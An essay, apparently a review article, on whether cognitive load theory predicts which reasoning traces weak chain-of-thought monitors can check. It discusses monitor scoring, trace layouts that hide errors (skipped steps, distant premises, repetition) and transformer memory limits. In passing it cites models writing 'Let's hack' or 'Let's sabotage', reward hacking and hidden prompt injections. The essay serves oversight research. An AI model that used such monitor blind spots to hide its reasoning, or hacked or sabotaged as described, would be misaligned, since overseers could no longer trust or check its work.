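# Does Cognitive Load Theory Predict Which Reasoning Traces Weak Monitors Can Check?

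## Cognitive load theory and the monitoring of reasoning traces

Cognitive load theory is an account of how the limits of human memory affect what people can learn from instruction. The educational psychologist John Sweller began developing it in the 1980s, and it has become one of the most popular theories in its field. Its main practical claim is that one presentation of the same material can be much harder for a beginner than another because it makes the beginner keep more new things in mind at once.

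Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write out intermediate reasoning before they give a final answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers and researchers often have a second, cheaper model check the trace, and when that model is less capable than the first, it is called a weak monitor. A weak monitor checking a trace is somewhat like a beginner reading an expert's solution. If the comparison holds, research on what overloads students should help predict which traces a weak monitor can check. It may not hold, because a language model does not read the way a person does, and a monitor reads to judge the reasoning rather than to learn from it.

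### Working memory and schemas

Cognitive load theory grew out of the finding that solving problems, the usual way students learn mathematics, is a rather poor way to learn how to solve them. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, trace the theory's roots to a 1982 paper by Sweller and Levine and its first full description to Sweller's *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). In the 1988 article, Sweller suggests that solving a problem and learning from it overlap too little as mental activities. A novice typically works by means-ends analysis, which involves comparing the present state of the problem with the goal, looking for a rule that narrows the difference, and setting a subgoal if no rule does so directly. This is an efficient way to reach an answer, but it uses up the mental capacity the student would need to notice what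 kind of problem it is and which move suits it.

Working memory holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. Sweller (1994), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design*, puts its limit at "no more than a few discrete items" at any time. Long-term memory is enormous and stores knowledge as schemas, which are mental structures that let a person treat many pieces of information as one. For example, a fluent reader takes in a long word whole, while a child learning to read has to work through the letters.

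Schemas are central to the theory because the tight limit on working memory applies only to new information. People retrieve familiar material from long-term memory already organised into schemas, and a large schema takes up no more working memory than a small one. On this view, expertise consists largely of having many schemas.

### Counting what a reader must hold in mind

Sweller's standard example is the school algebra problem of solving (a + b)/c = d for a. The full solution takes three lines.

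(a + b)/c = d

a + b = dc

a = dc − b

A student who has to find this solution must choose between moves without knowing where they lead. Subtracting b first, for instance, gives (a + b)/c − b = d − b, which is true and no help. Even a student who knows the right first move has several things to grasp together. Sweller lists five for the simpler equation a/b = c, and the list carries over to the first move here:

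1. Multiply the left side by c, which gives (a + b)c/c.
2. Do the same to the right side, to keep the two sides equal, which gives dc.
3. The equation is now (a + b)c/c = dc.
4. On the left, the c above the line cancels the c below it.
5. The equation is now a + b = dc.

Each item is an element, meaning anything the learner has to take in. The five interact because none has much point without the other four. Element interactivity is the number of elements a person must consider together to understand a step, given what they already know.

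The last condition is important because the same page of algebra can be more complex for one reader than for another. For most adults who once learned algebra, the whole manoeuvre is a single schema and the count is one. For a student who does not yet know what multiplying a fraction by its denominator produces, the first item splits in two and the count rises to six. Sweller concludes that nobody can measure element interactivity precisely without reference to the learner, though one can estimate it by assuming a certain level of knowledge and counting the elements.

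Element interactivity is also different from the number of elements. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* (Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student memorising fifty French words. The list is long and may be tedious to learn, but the student can learn that *chat* means cat without thinking about *chien*, so the elements hardly interact. Writing one correct French sentence involves far fewer words but much higher interactivity, because gender, articles, plurals and verb endings depend on one another.

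The theory divides the demand on working memory into two parts that add together. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, and a teacher can change it only by teaching something else or waiting until the student knows more. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. (Older accounts add a third kind, germane load, which Sweller and colleagues now treat as the share of working memory devoted to intrinsic load.) A clumsy presentation may do no harm when the material is simple, because the total load still fits in working memory. It does harm when the material already has many interacting elements and the presentation adds more.

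### Four effects on learners

Researchers have used the theory to derive a long list of effects, of which four bear most directly on written reasoning.

The worked-example effect is that novices learn more from studying full solutions than from solving the same problems. Someone reading the three lines of algebra above only has to see how each line follows from the one before, while someone solving the equation also has to search for the right steps.

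Guidance that helps a novice may not help a reader who already knows the domain, and may even hinder them. This effect, called expertise reversal, follows because element interactivity depends on the reader's knowledge. Kalyuga (2007) calls the learner's knowledge base the single most important cognitive characteristic that influences learning.

Split attention is the mental effort of combining pieces of information that are separated in space or time. Geometry textbooks tend to print a diagram with the steps of the solution underneath. Neither can be understood alone, so the reader has to match named angles to the drawing, which takes effort unrelated to geometry.

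The redundancy effect occurs when repeated or unnecessary material makes a reader do extra processing. If a fully labelled diagram already shows how blood flows through the heart, a reader has to process sentences describing the same flow before discovering that they add nothing. Putting the two sources together, which is the remedy for split attention, would make this worse because it would force the reader to go through the surplus text.

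Many of the experiments behind cognitive load theory did not measure load, as Sweller and colleagues acknowledge. The experimenters changed how they presented the material, tested what students had learned, and counted the expected result as support for the theory.

### Reasoning traces and their monitors

Unlike a worked example in a textbook, a reasoning trace is not written to teach a reader. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, and the trace takes whatever form helps the model reach them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the trace as a kind of working memory, because on hard enough tasks the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later. Traces can also be long. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), the twelve models compared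 had average trace lengths ranging from 686 to 5,716 tokens (words or fragments of words).

Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. Developers can then block the response, replace it or look into it further. Most early monitors were less capable language models that followed a written instruction and had no special training.

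Cost is one reason for using a weaker model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) breaks the expense of monitoring down into the tokens a monitor reads and the tokens it writes. In simplified form,

cost per trace = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written × number of samples),

where the number of samples is how many separate verdicts the operator averages. Prices per token differ by roughly a factor of ten between the cheapest and dearest classes of model, which adds up quickly for a developer who wants to check every trace. A monitor that reasons at length before its verdict writes ten to a hundred times as many tokens, so the saving from a small model can disappear if the small model needs to think hard. The other reason has to do with the future. If AI systems come to exceed human experts, then people will need some way to supervise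 a system more capable than any overseer they trust, and Roytburg and colleagues see legible traces as one route to that, provided that weaker monitors can find the gaps and errors in them.

A monitor may judge whether a trace is correct, as a teacher marks a proof, or look for misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test or following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A monitor must understand a derivation to catch a wrong sign in it, but it can catch some misbehaviour without following the technical work in the trace. Korbak and colleagues, for example, describe misbehaving models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces.

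The two jobs become more alike when a model reaches an acceptable result by unacceptable means. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models and found 24 that reached the right answer but contained a genuine error on the way. They compare these with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a route its designers did not intend, because in both cases the output looks fine and the fault lies in the process. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers often come with invalid traces in grade-school mathematics too, more so on harder problems. Checking only the answer would miss these faults.

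### Legibility

A trace's legibility is how well a given reader can follow and use it. Researchers have defined the word in several ways, mostly with different readers in mind. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) ask whether a human can read and follow the reasoning. They separately score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Roytburg and colleagues ask what a small language model can do with the trace. A human and a small model may well differ in which traces they can follow, just as two students may differ in whether they can follow a page of algebra.

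A reasoning trace could be easy to read and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish three properties of a trace: whether it is visible, whether it is faithful (reflects the computation inside the model), and whether it is monitorable (lets a monitor detect the behaviour it is looking for). Cognitive load theory has no bearing on whether a trace is faithful, because it concerns only how readers process a text.

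### Four things a weak model can do with a trace

Experiments on weak models and strong models' traces use "legible" or "useful" for at least four different achievements.

Roytburg and colleagues cut reasoning traces off at various points, gave the opening part to a small model and recorded whether it went on to the right answer. They call the benefit to the small model transfer utility. They used only traces that ended correctly, so the measure does not by itself show whether a small model would notice an incorrect trace. Because a small model might also do well by copying an answer that already appears in the text, they repeated the analysis on openings that did not contain the answer.

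It can judge a trace, by returning a verdict of sound or unsound on the whole.

Finding the error is a stricter test of a monitor than detecting that a trace contains one, since a monitor may correctly flag a trace but pick the wrong line. Yeadon and colleagues asked their monitors to identify the first false step. This task is hard for people as well. In their pilot study, six annotators marked the same 18 traces, and pairs of them agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a trace contained an error but only 43 percent of the time on exactly where it first went wrong.

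Finally, developers can train a weak model on traces. In this process, called distillation, a smaller student model learns from text that a stronger teacher model has produced, and is then tested on how well it solves new problems alone. Distillation is the closest of the four uses to what cognitive load theory describes, since the theory concerns lasting changes in what a learner knows. Continuing a trace, judging it and finding its errors all happen within a single reading and don't change the weak model. A type of trace could therefore be good training material but hard to check, or the reverse.

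### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a monitor reads 100 traces, of which 20 are wrong, and flags 25.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong traces | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound traces | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Precision is the share of flagged traces that are wrong, here 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of wrong traces that the monitor flags, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.67 here, and it is low whenever either is low. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the monitor above judges 85 of 100 traces correctly, while one that passed every trace unread would still judge 80 correctly and catch no wrong ones.

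F1 does not count the 70 sound traces that the monitor correctly passed, so some researchers also report specificity, the share of sound traces that pass (70 out of 80, or 0.875). Yeadon and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and this monitor scores about 0.81.

Precision depends heavily on how common wrong traces are. If the same monitor checked 10,000 traces of which only 100 were wrong, with unchanged recall and specificity, it would catch 75 of them and raise more than 1,200 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 6 percent. Serious misbehaviour is presumably rarer than wrong answers to physics problems, so operators have good reason to reduce false alarms, though this usually lowers recall somewhat. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, several times revised its monitor for cheating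 to reduce false alarms. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still have missed some cases.

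## What the theory predicts about reasoning traces

Suppose three concert tickets cost 40 dollars each, with a 25 percent discount and then a 10 percent tax on the reduced price. The tickets come to 120 dollars before the discount and 90 after it, the tax is 9 dollars, and the buyer pays 99. A model that mistakenly calculates the tax on the original price gets 12 dollars of tax and a total of 102.

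A weak monitor sees the problem and the model's trace and has to decide whether the trace is sound. The model could write up the same mistake in several ways, and cognitive load theory implies that some are harder to check than others.

### One mistake written four ways

With full steps, the faulty trace reads:

1. Three tickets cost 3 × 40 = 120 dollars.
2. The discount is 25 percent of 120, which is 30 dollars.
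3. The reduced price is 120 − 30 = 90 dollars.
4. The tax is 10 percent of 120, which is 12 dollars.
5. The total is 90 + 12 = 102 dollars.

The mistake is in line 4. To see it, a checker has to consider together the tax rule from the problem, the reduced price of 90 dollars, and the 120 dollars that line 4 uses instead. That makes three elements, assuming simple arithmetic adds no load.

With skipped steps, the trace might be a single sentence: "After the discount and the tax, the three tickets come to 102 dollars." The checker then has to compute five missing values (120, 30, 90, 9 and 99) from five facts (the number of tickets, the price, the discount, the tax rule and the stated total). Even then, the check shows only that the total is wrong, not which mistake produced it. The model may have taxed the original price, or it may have subtracted the 10 percent tax from the 25 percent discount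 and taken 15 percent off, which also gives 102.

A trace with distant premises might open with the tax rule and the reduced price, then contain a page about a 15-dollar parking fee and a 55-dollar dinner, and only then give the tax on the tickets as 10 percent of 120. The checker needs the same three elements as before, but it also has to look back for two of them and ignore two other sums of money.

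The version with repetition keeps the five lines and adds four sentences such as "So that is 120 dollars for the three" and "Yes, 120 minus 30 is 90". The checker has to read all four to determine that they add nothing.

| Version | What the checker must deal with | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Full steps | Tax rule, reduced price, amount taxed | 3 |
| Skipped steps | Five stated facts, five unstated values | 10 |
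| Distant premises | The same three as with full steps, two searches, two irrelevant sums | 7 |
| Repetition | The same three as with full steps, four repeats | 7 |

Counting searches as elements follows Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*. For one geometry problem, they count about eight elements, most of them searches for angles, when the text is separate from the diagram, and two when the steps are printed on it.

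These counts are rough, and they depend on how finely the material is divided into elements. Sweller counted five elements in the equation a/b = c in 1994, while Chen and colleagues count 28 for a novice and one for an expert. A count is therefore useful only in comparison with another made by the same rule, and Chen and colleagues expect only very large differences to show up in experiments. The difference between three and ten may be large enough, but two counts of seven are no reason to think that distance and repetition do equal harm.

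The counts also depend on the monitor. A strong monitor that treats the whole problem as 120 × 0.75 × 1.1 only has to compare 99 with 102, so it can check the one-sentence trace about as easily as any other.

### Five predictions

Cognitive load theory predicts that weak monitors will catch more errors in traces that show full steps. This prediction extends the worked-example effect to checking. A monitor that reads a one-sentence trace has to solve the problem itself, while one that reads a full trace only has to compare the written steps.

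Element interactivity predicts that monitors will miss errors at steps that combine many unstated quantities, and that the length of a trace will matter little in itself. A hundred-line trace in which each line depends on three nearby elements should be easier to check than a three-line trace in which one line depends on ten.

Expertise reversal predicts that detail which helps a weak monitor stops helping a strong one, or gets in its way. This is a claim about two monitors at once. If A is a monitor's accuracy, then

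benefit of detail = A(full steps) − A(skipped steps),

and the benefit should be positive for the weak monitor and close to zero or negative for the strong one. Suppose that a weak monitor improves from 0.60 to 0.80 when it gets full steps. That result fits the theory, but it fits equally well with the duller idea that full steps are better for everyone. Only a second, stronger monitor can tell the two apart, say by going from 0.92 to 0.90 on the same traces. Even then there is a trap, because a strong monitor that already scores 0.98 has almost no room to improve, and its small benefit may reflect the ceiling of the test. An outright drop, or a small benefit on problems that the strong monitor finds hard, would be better evidence.

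The split-attention effect implies that monitors make more errors when a fact appears in a trace far from the step that uses it. A fair test would change this distance by reordering sentences without rewording them. Adding filler would also make the trace longer and more cluttered, so the extra errors could come from the distance, the length or the clutter.

Repetition should raise the error rate too, even when every repeated sentence is true.

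As with students, presentation should matter only when the material is hard for the reader. Many small models can now solve the ticket problem easily, so they would probably check all four versions equally well. An experimenter would need problems near the limit of what the weak monitor can do.

### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose the trace with distant premises adds a reminder just before the tax: "The reduced price, as found above, is 90 dollars." The reminder should help according to the split-attention effect, because it saves the checker a search, but it should harm according to the redundancy effect, because it repeats what the trace has already stated. Writing out every step creates a similar conflict, since each added line pushes the tax rule further from where the trace applies it.

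Cognitive load theory predicts that extra text helps readers who need it and harms those who could have managed without it. A reminder should therefore help when the original statement is far away and harm when it is one line up. But the distance at which a reminder starts to help depends on the reader's knowledge, which nobody can measure exactly. Researchers can therefore explain either result afterward, by saying that the monitor needed the reminders if they helped and did not need them if they harmed. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) acknowledges some critics' complaint that explanations made after the fact can make the theory impossible to refute.

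The remedy is to commit in advance to a prediction that data could contradict. For a given monitor, one could predict that the benefit of a reminder starts below zero and grows steadily with distance, and that it turns positive at a shorter distance for weak monitors than for strong ones.

### Learning from a trace and checking it

A more basic objection is that cognitive load theory is about learning, while a monitor judges a reasoning trace without learning from it. Something that helps people learn may therefore not help a monitor judge a trace.

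Some of the theory still applies when the reader is checking a trace rather than learning from it. The theory attributes poor learning to poor understanding during reading, and a reader who cannot understand a step can hardly judge it either. People's immediate performance also falls as element interactivity rises. In an experiment in *How a first impression biases cognitive load assessments*, every participant solved the task with the lowest interactivity, while 77.8 percent solved the middle one and 68.5 percent the hardest. When the hardest task came first, only 54.3 percent solved it. However, these participants were solving problems, which is a different task from checking someone else's solution.

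The worked-example effect is the least secure of the five in this respect. As Kirschner and colleagues explain it, a worked example lightens the load because the student can trust that each step is suitable and doesn't have to weigh the alternatives. A monitor can't assume this. In line 4 of the ticket trace, the checker needs to think of the alternative move, taxing 90 dollars. Full steps save the monitor from having to work out a solution path, but it still has to question each step. A monitor that trusted the steps as a student does would accept the 12 dollars. The benefit of full steps should therefore be smaller for checking than for learning.

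### What could play the part of working memory

People lose new information within seconds unless they keep it in mind, but a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, keeps its whole input available. At each position in the text, a mechanism called attention takes a weighted average of what all the earlier positions contain, with weights that add up to one. The model can still look up the reduced price if it appeared four pages earlier. So it isn't obvious that a transformer has anything to overload.

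The monitor certainly has enough storage. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), De Langis, Park and colleagues asked six open models to repeat strings of 50 digits. All six did so almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven digits. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), models scored so close to the maximum on human memory tests that the researchers had to add an artificial bottleneck to make a model behave like a person.

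Results change when a model has to use what it has stored. De Langis and colleagues asked six models to recite 15 digits in reverse order. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 83 percent, and the larger model in each family did better. Checking a trace is more like reversing digits than repeating them, because the monitor also has to work with what it has stored.

The best evidence for a limit that resembles working memory comes from the n-back task, in which a person sees a stream of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters on this task. All of them got worse as n grew, and, like people, they tended to report false matches when a letter matched one at a nearby but wrong distance. When the models missed a true match, the parts of the network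 that contributed most to the task had usually attended to the right letter. They had attended elsewhere on only 16 percent of misses at n = 2, and on 7 or 8 percent at n = 3 and 4.

Gong then intervened inside the models. Sharpening their attention hardly helped, but partly erasing the identity of the other letters improved performance in 42 of 43 cases. With this erasure, the largest model did better at n = 3 than it had without it at n = 2. The models had attended to the right item but misread it because other items interfered. A monitor with this weakness could attend to the 90 dollars in line 3 and still fail to flag line 4, because 120 appears many times nearby.

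Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found a related kind of interference. They gave models a series of updates to the same items and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily towards zero as overwritten values accumulated, even though the right value appeared just before the question. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews such results and adds that larger models resist interference better, while a longer context window brings no clear advantage. An operator therefore cannot protect a small monitor from a cluttered trace just by choosing one with a longer context window.

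There is also some evidence that weaker models can keep track of less. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs of names and values a model can take in before its recall falls halfway to chance. Across 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters, this capacity ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test could register. Among models of up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as size to the power 0.82, so doubling the size raised it by about three quarters. Size was not the only factor, since one older family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs across a 29-fold range of sizes.

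Interference explains why clutter hurts, but not why elements that interact should be worse than elements that don't. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) come closer to explaining that with a mathematical result in *Lost in Transmission*. They imagine cutting a model's input in two at any point. The later part may receive only a short summary of the earlier part, made without access to the later part, plus a few tokens that it retrieves one at a time. A problem is easy if a fixed amount of both is enough however long the input gets, and hard if the amount has to grow with the input.

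Suppose a model must check whether any earlier number in a list cancels the last one, meaning that the two add up to zero (in clock arithmetic, where totals wrap round). This is easy, because the model can test each earlier number against the last separately. Checking whether any two earlier numbers together cancel the last one is hard, because whether one number is relevant depends on another that the model isn't looking at. This dependence is a fairly close formal counterpart of element interactivity. Schnabel and colleagues conjecture that real models have a small fixed allowance, and versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did fail on quite small instances of the hard problems while coping with the easy ones.

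They also prove that writing out intermediate steps can turn any hard problem a computer can solve into a series of easy ones, though the series may be impractically long. This result supports the prediction about full steps but also limits it, because a monitor that is allowed to reason at length before its verdict can write the missing steps itself. Skipped steps should do the most damage to monitors that answer immediately, which are also the cheapest to run.

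Poor scores on memory tasks may, however, have other causes. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) examined which letters models retrieved and found that the weakest models, when told to look two places back, consistently looked one place back. They had misunderstood the task. Middling models began correctly but drifted as their own mistakes accumulated. The best model picked the right letter 57 percent of the time at ten places back, and 72 percent after worked demonstrations of the easier versions. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain Gong's results, since that study supplied the correct answers to earlier items, and the rule that best fitted a model's responses was the wrong one in only 14 of 90 cases. But any weak monitor that does badly on a complicated instruction may have misunderstood it.

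The details of human cognitive load don't always carry over to language models, either. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that, across 39 models, interference impairs memory for recent information more than for early information, which is the opposite of the human pattern. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, found no internal signal common to every kind of awkward presentation, which is evidence against the idea that they all use up one shared capacity.

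Small transformers seem to have a limit on how much information they can combine at once. It comes from interference and narrow internal communication, whereas the human limit comes partly from forgetting. This evidence makes the five predictions worth testing, but it doesn't justify applying the human numbers to transformers or assuming that distance and repetition draw on the same resource.

### Liu and Yu's mapping

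Liu and Yu (2025), in *Cognitive Load Traces as Symbolic and Visual Accounts of Deep Model Cognition*, go further and assign each kind of load to signals inside the model. (Their "traces" are records of these signals over time, not written reasoning.) At each step t of the text that the model is producing,

- intrinsic load = α₁ × attention entropy + α₂ × dispersion,
- extraneous load = β₁ × cache misses + β₂ × instability,
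- germane load = γ₁ × (1 − consolidation) + γ₂ × (1 − reuse).

Attention entropy is high when the model spreads its attention over many positions, and dispersion measures how much its internal representations differ from layer to layer. Cache misses are failed look-ups in the store of earlier computations, and instability is the distance between two versions of the model's probabilities for the next token. Consolidation measures how far successive layers change the representation in the same direction, and reuse measures how often the model attends strongly to concepts already in use. The overall index is a weighted sum of the three loads.

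Liu and Yu report that 73 percent of reasoning errors coincided with spikes in extraneous load. When they used the index to adjust how GPT-4o-mini generated text, the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 65.1 to 70.2 percent.

This mapping doesn't let us infer a monitor's load from its internal signals. Liu and Yu never vary how the material is presented, so their extraneous load describes only how smoothly the computation runs. Instability is also close to plain uncertainty, so we would expect errors to come with it, and they don't say how often the same spikes accompany correct steps. It is also unclear how they obtained the signals for GPT-4o-mini, since OpenAI does not give outsiders access to that model's attention weights.

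Liu and Yu's index is also hard to use for ranking traces, because they rescale every signal by its median and spread within the same sequence. A trace that is hard throughout therefore gets about the same typical score as one that is easy throughout, and the index can show only which moments stand out. They also measured models that were writing answers, not checking them. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) applies cognitive load theory to language models too, but only as a design analogy, and makes no claim about the inside of a transformer.

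### Three rival accounts

If a weak monitor misses the mistake in the ticket trace, the load account's explanation is that the trace demanded too much processing at once. Three other explanations predict some of the same results.

On the knowledge account, the monitor lacks a fact or skill that the trace assumes. If the ticket problem omitted the convention that tax applies after the discount, because local buyers all know it, a monitor that didn't know the convention would accept line 4 in any layout. Adding a sentence that states the convention would fix this. Cognitive load theory also predicts that knowledge helps, so an advantage for better-informed monitors wouldn't distinguish the two accounts. Varying the layout would, because layout should make no difference to a monitor that only lacks knowledge.

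Adapala's experiment shows how easily missing knowledge can be confused with excessive load. It added irrelevant text to questions that needed several steps of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85 percent of the questions correctly without the added text and did worse as more was added, as the load account would predict. Two smaller models, from the Llama and Mistral families, scored zero on every version, including the one without irrelevant text, so that text cannot explain their failure. They may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or the questions may have been too demanding for them even without the added text, and we cannot tell which from a score of zero.

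The familiarity account holds that monitors do badly on text unlike their training data. Full steps resemble textbook solutions, which are plentiful in that data, so on this account they should help even if they don't reduce load. Rewriting a trace in an unusual notation while keeping every step would test this. The load account predicts little change in accuracy once the monitor can read the symbols, while the familiarity account predicts a clear drop. Another test is to compare whether a monitor's errors follow the element count or perplexity, a measure of how poorly the monitor predicts the text.

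According to the missing-information account, the trace leaves out something that any check would need. Suppose a trace includes a tax of 12 dollars, but neither the trace nor the problem gives the tax rate. No monitor could verify the figure, however capable it was. This account and the load account both predict that fuller traces help weak monitors, but their predictions differ for strong ones. Under the missing-information account, supplying the absent information should help strong monitors too, so there should be no expertise reversal.

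| Change to the trace | Load | Knowledge | Familiarity | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a premise next to its use | Helps weak monitors | No effect | Helps only if the new order is more usual | No effect |
| Repeat true statements | Harms | No effect | Harms only if such repetition is unusual | No effect |
| State a convention that the trace assumed | Helps, more so near its use | Helps monitors that did not know it | Little effect | Helps only if no monitor could have known it |
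| Reword in textbook style, same steps | Little effect | No effect | Helps | No effect |

Moving a premise is the most informative of these changes because the monitor gets the same sentences in a different order. In the ticket trace with distant premises, an experimenter could move the sentence giving the reduced price to just before the tax. If weak monitors then caught the mistake more often, ignorance or missing information could not explain the improvement, and controlling for perplexity would account for most of any effect of familiarity.

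## Experiments with people who learn from or check written reasoning

All five predictions are based on experiments with students. If the effects are small or unreliable in students, there is little reason to look for them in language models. If they disappear when people check a text instead of learning from it, we may learn nothing about monitors from them.

### The size of the learning effects

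Educational researchers usually express the difference between two ways of teaching as

d = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

The standard deviation measures how much students' scores vary, so d allows comparisons between experiments that used different tests. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis (pooling the results of many experiments) that found a worked-example effect of d = 0.57. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied worked examples would outscore about 72 percent of those who only solved problems.

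Other findings point the opposite way. People tend to remember an answer better if they produce it than if they read it. A meta-analysis of 86 studies estimated an effect size of 0.40 for this generation effect. Students also tend to remember more of what they have studied if they take a test on it than if they study it again. Two meta-analyses estimated effect sizes of 0.50 and 0.56 for this testing effect.

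The review *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018), which Sweller co-wrote, explains the conflict by element interactivity. Its best example is a geometry experiment. When novices had to learn formulas, which they could take in one at a time, those who generated the answers did better than those who read them. When they had to learn to use the formulas to solve problems, those who read full solutions did better. More expert students, for whom the problems had also become simple, gained from generating the answers.

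The result for the more expert students is important because the kind of problem was the same but the reader was different. Without it, one could object that the outcome was due to the difference between memorising a formula and solving a problem, and not to complexity. Later experiments found the same pattern, including on delayed tests.

The evidence on the testing effect is similar but less consistent. In two experiments, primary school children learned to read a bus timetable better by studying a second worked example than by solving a problem. A third experiment, with a test a week later, also did not find the usual advantage of solving problems. Students learning to find faults in electrical circuits did equally well at first whether they only studied examples or also solved problems, but those who only studied examples did better on a later test. Several further experiments with similar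 circuit problems found no testing effect. So on complex material, the benefit of working without a solution fairly reliably disappears, but reading a solution is clearly better only some of the time.

Similarly, a monitor can read a trace step by step or solve the problem itself and compare answers. By analogy, reading should work better on problems that are complex for that monitor, but not on easy ones. The analogy is loose because these experiments tested what students could do afterwards.

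The effect of split attention also depends on the reader. *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (de Jong, 2009) describes an experiment in which students learned how a bicycle pump works from an animation and a spoken explanation. Students who got both at once did better than those who got one after the other. But the benefit was strong only among students with high spatial ability, though we might have expected weaker students to need the help most. An experiment on segmenting multimedia lessons fit that expectation better, since unsegmented lessons did the most harm to students with low working memory capacity.

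De Jong cites another experiment, in which redundant information helped students as long as it was short and close to what it referred to. Repeating a result just before using it, as in "The reduced price, as found above, is 90 dollars," meets both conditions, unlike a page of repeated calculations. Such a reminder would probably help a person reading the ticket trace.

### Expertise reversal

The largest body of evidence on expertise reversal is a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), *A cornerstone of adaptivity*. It covers 176 effect sizes from 60 experimental studies with 5,924 participants, according to Malamed's *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* gives the main results: students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while students with a lot of prior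 knowledge learned less with high support (d = −0.428).

The two effects are close in size, but Malamed reports that Tetzlaff and colleagues concluded that giving help to novices has a stronger effect than withholding it from experts. If the human results carry over to monitors, an operator who doesn't know how capable a monitor is should lean towards more detail.

Because the two effects are nearly equal and opposite, a study can also easily miss both. In a group with equal numbers of novices and experts, the average benefit of support would be only about 0.04. An experiment that averages over weak and strong monitors could likewise show no effect of detail even when detail makes a large difference to each group.

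Expertise reversal is stronger in higher education than in schools, though few studies have looked at young children. It is weaker in languages and the humanities. "Low" and "high" prior knowledge are relative, and as Learning & the Brain points out, no exact line separates them, so teachers cannot tell from the results where support should stop.

It is less clear whether the harm to experts will carry over to models. One explanation for the harm is that experts waste working memory processing what they already know. Too much support may also make knowledgeable students feel they have no freedom, which reduces their motivation. Wesenberg and colleagues add that students may skim examples that require nothing of them, and that advanced students may need practice recalling what they know. A monitor that reads a trace once doesn't need this practice, and there is little reason to think it gets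 bored. So the figure of −0.428 probably overstates the harm extra detail would do to a strong monitor.

### The dispute over measuring load

These experiments show that presentation affects learning, but they don't show that it does so by changing cognitive load. Many researchers never measure load. De Jong complains that they infer it from test scores instead, so they use a low score as evidence of overload and then use overload to explain the same score.

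The distinction between kinds of load makes this problem worse, because researchers can choose the kind after seeing the scores. They did so in two studies. In one, students who practised on problems with varied stories reported a higher load and did better on new problems, and the researchers concluded that the extra load must have been germane, the kind that contributes to learning. In the other, students who drew their own diagrams did worse than students who received finished ones, and the researchers concluded that drawing had imposed extraneous load.

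The most common direct measure of cognitive load is a single question on which students rate their mental effort, often from one to nine. In some versions they rate difficulty instead, and the scales range from 5 points to 100. In one experiment the best-performing group rated its load at about 3 out of 7, while in another the worst-performing group gave about 2.5. De Jong lists 14 studies in which presentation affected performance but not rated load, and two in which it affected rated load but not performance.

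A rating also cannot show whether a student's working memory was full. Every group in an experiment might have been overloaded, or none. A better method, which few researchers have used, is to give students a second task while they learn, such as reacting to a colour change on the screen, and measure how much they slow down.

Sweller (2023), in *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory*, replies to the related criticism that experiments have often failed to reproduce the theory's effects. He argues that when researchers test the same idea with different materials or students, a failure may show that the theory left out something relevant, not that anyone collected the data badly. Theorists separated intrinsic from extraneous load to explain why effects at first seemed to come and go at random. They also stopped counting germane load separately when it produced no effects of its own.

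This reply is partly fair, because element interactivity led to new predictions that the geometry experiments confirmed. But adding a condition after each failure doesn't make a theory more credible until someone tests the condition on new data. The commentator Downes wonders whether a theory that simply adapts to contrary results can be proved at all.

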